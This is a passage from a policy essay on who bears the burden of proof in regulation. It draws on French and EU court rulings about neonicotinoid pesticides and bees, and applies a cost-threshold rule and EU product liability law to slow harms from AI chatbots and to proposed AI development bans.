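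Joint studies work badly when one side gains from delay, because that side can negotiate over the design for years while the product stays in use. A regulator could set a deadline and choose the design if the two sides hadn't agreed by then.

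## Who has to prove harm or safety

Regulators often have to decide about a product before studies have established whether it is harmful. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. Arguments about it often mix up three questions: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and whether the product stays in use while the evidence is missing. A law can set a separate rule for each. For example, it could require a company to pay for studies but allow sales to continue until the studies show harm.

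The French agriculture ministry treated the same insecticide differently on two crops when the evidence was inconclusive. In January 2001 it extended the suspension of Gaucho on sunflowers for two years. The minister later explained, in his reply to Merville's *Question écrite n° 5987*, a written parliamentary question, that the suspension continued because official experts had reviewed the new studies and reached no clear conclusion. A year after the extension, with the science still unsettled, the ministry renewed its permission for maize for ten years. Inconclusive evidence thus counted against Bayer on sunflowers and against the beekeepers on maize. The economic stakes may partly explain the difference. According to Maxim and van der Sluijs, sunflowers brought in only 10% of Gaucho's revenue, and France grew about two and a half times as much maize.

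### What French judges required of the ministry

The minister based the sunflower suspension on the precautionary principle, which does not specify how much suspicion is enough to justify action. Bayer challenged the suspension in 1999 before the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, and seed producers including Monsanto and Limagrain brought a similar case. Although the minister had not shown that Gaucho harmed bees, the judges upheld the suspension because he had properly assessed research that gave reason to doubt its safety.

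The beekeepers sued over coated maize. In October 2002 the judges told the ministry to reconsider because it had not established how much maize pollen bees collect or what the contaminated pollen does to them. The ministry refused a ban again in 2003, and in March 2004 the judges sent the decision back again because nobody had assessed the effects on larvae. Neither ruling found that coated maize harmed bees. French law allowed a product only if the assessment had established that it was harmless, so missing evidence was a reason to refuse permission. The 2002 ruling rejected the beekeepers' request for a ban on coated beet seed, according to Morel-A-L'Huissier's *Question écrite n° 5986*.

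A later case shows the drawback of writing a test into law. The Conseil d'Etat's *De l'évaluation des risque lors de l'autorisation d'un produit phytosanitaire* (2011) annulled two permissions for Cruiser, Syngenta's thiamethoxam seed coating, because the food safety agency had not considered the hazard quotient. The ministry objected, reasonably, that the quotient does not suit coated seed, but the judges answered that the law made no exception. A quotient above 50 ruled out permission unless a proper assessment showed no unacceptable effect on larvae, behaviour or colony survival. The agency had not shown this either, because it lacked long-term data and had drawn a conclusion only about the short term.

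### Bayer's challenge to the 2013 restrictions

In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids that the EU had already approved. Two studies published in March 2012 had prompted it to ask EFSA for a review. EFSA thought the doses in those studies were higher than bees normally encounter in nectar. But in January 2013 its review found a high acute risk from several uses, including imidacloprid on sunflowers, and many gaps in the data. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions in court.

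In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court dismissed the pesticide makers' case. The judges held that a company seeking approval must show that its substance meets the conditions. To withdraw an approval early, the Commission must show that the substance no longer meets them. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt, not conjecture, though the science may remain uncertain. An authority may not demand proof that there is no risk, because such proof is generally impossible. The judges left the choice of an acceptable risk to political institutions, which may consider how severe, reversible and delayed the harm would be.

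Bayer appealed and lost again. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union added that once the Commission has shown reasonable doubt, the burden of proof returns to the company. The Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to fill the gaps in the data. Bayer's existing approval did not require the Commission to meet a stricter standard of proof either.

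A company can therefore lose a useful product over a risk that later turns out not to exist. The General Court accepted this, acknowledging that EFSA might have ruled out some of the risks with more time. But it also set limits. The Commission had banned spraying the substances on leaves, a use EFSA had not assessed, and offered two explanations of how this could expose bees. The judges rejected one because the studies on both sides were weak. They accepted the other, that spray falls on the soil and roots take it up.

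### Renewal and the proposal for unlimited approvals

An EU approval usually lasts 10 to 15 years. To keep it, the company must apply for renewal, and regulators then reassess the substance using current science. The company therefore has to show at fixed intervals that the substance is safe, even if no one has raised concerns about it.

| Situation | Who must produce evidence | What it must show | While it is missing |
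|---|---|---|---|
| First EU approval | The company | The substance meets the criteria | Nobody may sell it |
| Renewal | The company | The substance meets current criteria | Approval expires unless regulators extend it |
| Early review | The Commission, then the company | Reasonable doubt, then that the criteria are met | Sales continue until the Commission acts |
| General chatbot in most places | Usually whoever alleges harm | Depends on the law they use | Use continues |

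The EU banned the outdoor use of imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam after an early review. Thiacloprid lost its approval at a routine renewal, mainly because of concerns about groundwater and human health. Beekeepers had not campaigned about either issue, so this example shows how a routine check can raise concerns that campaigners have not.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the end date from most approvals. Regulators would reassess a substance only if a specific concern arose, though the most hazardous would still need periodic renewal. The Commission argues that regulators could then concentrate on the riskiest substances and that administrative costs would fall by 25 to 35%, according to the Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. In some cases, the proposal would also allow up to three years to use up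 stocks of a banned product. For the larger food and feed package that includes this proposal, the European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* reports estimated savings for businesses of €335.6 million a year from 2027, rising by €93 million a year from 2029.

The present system is slow. But Moore, in *Simplification Sandwich*, cites leaked emails in which EFSA's director estimated that €15 million and 50 more staff could cut the backlog from eight years to three. The director said he had been speaking generally, not about the proposal. If the estimate is right, the EU could remove much of the delay without giving up renewal.

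PAN Europe objects that the change would move the burden of proof from industry to scientists and campaigners. The legal shift is smaller than this suggests, because under the 2021 judgment the burden returns to the company once there is reasonable doubt. The practical effect is more serious, because a company would have less reason to pay for new studies until somebody else had found a problem, and slow harms are the problems outsiders are least likely to find.

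PAN Europe also warned that 49 synthetic pesticides could receive unlimited approval on 1 January 2027. The European Parliament will not vote on unlimited approvals before 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026). Fifty-two learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries had called on 23 November for an independent evaluation of the proposal.

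### When suspicion is enough

A regulator who cannot wait for certainty can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the product does the suspected harm. B is the benefit lost by restricting a harmless product. H is the harm avoided by restricting a harmful one, minus the benefits lost with it. Restriction is the better choice on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

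which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

If H is four times B, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A regulator should then restrict a product that has a 25% chance of being harmful, even though it is probably harmless.

The rule could have justified treating sunflowers and maize differently without the minister's mistaken argument that bees have no reason to visit maize. The French technical centre for oilseed crops rated the risk from soil pests as low or zero in most sunflower-growing areas, so sunflower farmers had little to lose. Farmers often grow maize in the same field year after year, which can increase pests, so B was probably larger for maize and the threshold higher.

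Reversibility changes the threshold considerably. Suppose a decisive study takes two years, and the product brings 1 unit of benefit in that time. If the product is harmful, it also does 5 units of damage, so H, the net harm, is 4.

| Case | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage stops when use stops | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Damage continues after withdrawal and doubles in total | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The restriction is hard to lift and costs three times the benefit | 3 | 4 | 43% |
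| Other precautions halve the damage | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |

If the study takes four years instead of two, and benefit and damage both grow steadily, B and H double and the threshold stays at 20%. But damage from a slow harm may grow faster than the benefit. If the damage quadruples to 20 units while the benefit doubles to 2, H is 18 and the threshold falls to 10%. Waiting therefore does the most damage when harms build up.

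New evidence should change p, but only slightly if the study is weak. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system lowers a skill by 0.05 SD. If a trial with 9% power, like the earlier example with 500 people, finds no significant effect, the probability falls only to 29%. After the same result from a trial with 80% power, it would fall to about 8%. With a threshold of 20%, only the larger trial would justify lifting a restriction, so a restricted company would have a reason to pay for the larger trial.

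The rule does not supply the numbers, and it adds together gains and losses that fall to different people. Farmers benefited from coated seed, while beekeepers bore the suspected losses. The EU courts partly settle this conflict by putting health and the environment ahead of economic interests, which amounts to giving H extra weight.

### What the French bans cost farmers

The losses a ban causes are often as uncertain as the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2005 French farmers reported losing 500,000 tonnes of maize, worth €50 million. Some attributed the loss to the ban on coated seed, others to the hot, dry summer. Maxim and van der Sluijs point out that the worst maize yield between 1995 and 2007 came in 2003, before the ban, and the best in 2007, after it.

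That makes a large national loss unlikely, but good weather could hide serious damage on particular farms, much as replacement colonies hid losses in the national count of hives. Researchers would have had to compare similar fields with and without coated seed to measure the loss. Nobody assessed what farmers might have lost through poorer pollination while they were using coated seed, either.

The evidence of need was stronger for sugar beet. Aphids spread a virus through the crop, and after heavy losses France decided in 2020 to allow coated seed again for three years, according to Bloomberg's *Bayer Loses Fight Over Chemicals EU Blamed for Killing Bees* (2021). France dropped the third year after the Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that member states could not make such exceptions for seed treatments the EU had expressly banned.

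Substitutes can also reduce the benefit of a ban. In 2002 an official adviser named only two really effective alternatives to Gaucho for certain maize pests: terbufos, which was about to leave the EU market, and Régent TS, which beekeepers also suspected. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that Bayer and Syngenta warned that farmers would return to older chemicals if the EU banned neonicotinoids. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but sulfoxaflor shows that a replacement can also do harm. H should therefore include only the difference in harm between the product and whatever people would use instead.

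### Should AI developers have to show that their products are safe?

The argument for shifting the burden to AI developers has five premises:

1. Developers can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
2. Without a legal duty, they will often not produce it.
3. While the evidence is missing, users and other people bear any harm.
4. Some of that harm may be hard to undo.
5. Keeping a product off the market until the developer has the evidence would cost less than the harm this prevents.

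The premise about cost is mostly right because developers have usage records and holdout groups, though schools and hospitals hold many of the results that matter. Many developers plausibly would not look for harms without a duty to do so, although some have published unfavourable findings voluntarily. The third premise is true, but the same people also get the benefits in the meantime.

Evidence that the harm is hard to undo is weaker. Lasting harm is plausible when children never learn a skill, but less so for adults' loneliness, which fell after a two-week break. Nobody has shown that the last premise holds for general chatbots. The first three premises are enough to justify making developers study their products and publish the results. Keeping products off the market until they do so is justified only if all five premises hold.

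The EU courts accept the objection that nobody can prove a product safe, so a workable duty would have to name an outcome and a limit. For example, a developer might have to rule out a loss of more than 0.05 SD in reading, which takes about 4,950 people per group if the true effect is zero. If the law named 20 unrelated outcomes and each test had 80% power, a harmless product would have about a 99% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.8^20). Giving it a 95% chance of passing all 20 would take about 15,800 people per group. A large company could manage that, but a small one probably could not, so perhaps the duty should apply only above a certain number of users.

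A larger problem with slow harms is that banning all use would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to lift the ban. The nearest alternative is a limited release with a holdout group that does not use the system.

Restriction would also deprive people of benefits that researchers have measured. A two-year wait would have denied students in Sierra Leone their gains from a restrained tutor. Some students elsewhere might have turned to an ordinary chatbot that gives answers. As with maize, restricting the safer product could leave people using a more harmful one.

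### Between permission and prohibition

A regulator can permit a product for a limited time and require new evidence before extending the permission. France tried this with the pesticide Cruiser, permitting it for one year at a time while trials of the long-term risk to bees continued. The Conseil d'Etat (2011) annulled one of these permissions. On the day he granted it, the minister had announced a complete re-examination of the product's safety at the end of the year. The judges concluded that he could not have considered its safety sufficiently established. The law required him to give permission for ten years if he considered it established, and to refuse if he did not.

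Legislators who want temporary permission for AI systems would need to provide for it explicitly. Because developers replace models so often, the permission should cover a lasting feature, such as memory, rather than one version of a model. After a few years, however, so many people may depend on the feature that no regulator dares to let the permission lapse.

Another possibility is to leave the product in use but require the developer to complete a study by a deadline, or accept a restriction, if a signal of harm crosses an agreed level. This resembles the 2021 judgment, in which reasonable doubt returned the burden of proof to Bayer. The approach requires little effort when there is no sign of harm, but it works only if somebody is monitoring for the signal. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues might be enough to require a longer trial of chatbots and loneliness, but it would not be enough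 to justify restricting chatbots.

Courts can also use legal presumptions. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Bogen suggests learning from lawsuits over toxic substances, where courts have had to deal with uncertain causes. US law, for example, presumes that the herbicide Agent Orange caused certain diseases in veterans who served in Vietnam, so the veterans do not have to prove it. The government inevitably compensates some people who would have fallen ill anyway. For AI, a court could presume harm if a developer had a duty to run a study and failed to do so, which would remove the advantage of skipping the study.

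### Which losses EU product liability covers

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 contains some presumptions of this kind. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. It must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

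The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. A person could therefore claim for clinical depression caused by a defective chatbot. Claims for increased loneliness, worse writing skills or an unfairly low ranking by a hiring program would need to rely on another law.

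Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it. This defence could protect a developer during the years before researchers detect a slow harm. It is weaker while the developer still controls the product, for example through updates, because later knowledge also counts. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

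Even strong evidence of average harm may not help an individual. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, and simply adds cases to those that would have happened anyway, the chance that it caused a given case is

(R − 1) / R

In the earlier example, doctors who used the AI tool came to miss 15 adenomas instead of 12, so R is 1.25 and the chance that the tool caused any one of the misses is 20%. That chance exceeds 50% only if the risk more than doubles. A court that asks whether the tool more likely than not caused the injury would therefore reject every patient's claim, although the tool harmed three of the 15. The court could instead award each of the 15 a fifth of their losses, which would make the company pay the right total, but courts do not usually do this.

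### A lawsuit, a proposed ban and resilience

A lawsuit can also ask a court to stop a practice instead of compensating victims. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. These warnings show that the leaders take the danger seriously, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is, and they concern catastrophe rather than slow harm.

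The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would settle the matter by law. The act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Congress has not passed it. Judging by the headline, critics think the ban would also cover existing systems. If they are right, B would be much larger.

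Supporters can answer that H would be enormous. If it were 10,000 times B, the threshold would be only about 0.01%. But by this reasoning, a sufficiently terrible outcome would justify restricting almost anything, however speculative the danger. The EU courts' refusal to accept conjecture guards against that. The argument also does not apply to slow harms such as a small loss of skill, for which H is much closer to B.

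Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. To build resilience to slow harms, hospitals could schedule sessions in which doctors work without AI, and schools could keep some handwritten exams. Nobody has to prove who is right about AI before taking these measures. If the measures halve the damage in the earlier example, the threshold for restriction rises from 20% to 40%, so a regulator can tolerate more uncertainty without imposing a ban. But hospitals and schools would bear most of the cost unless developers had to contribute, and these measures can protect only the skills that somebody has thought to practise or test.
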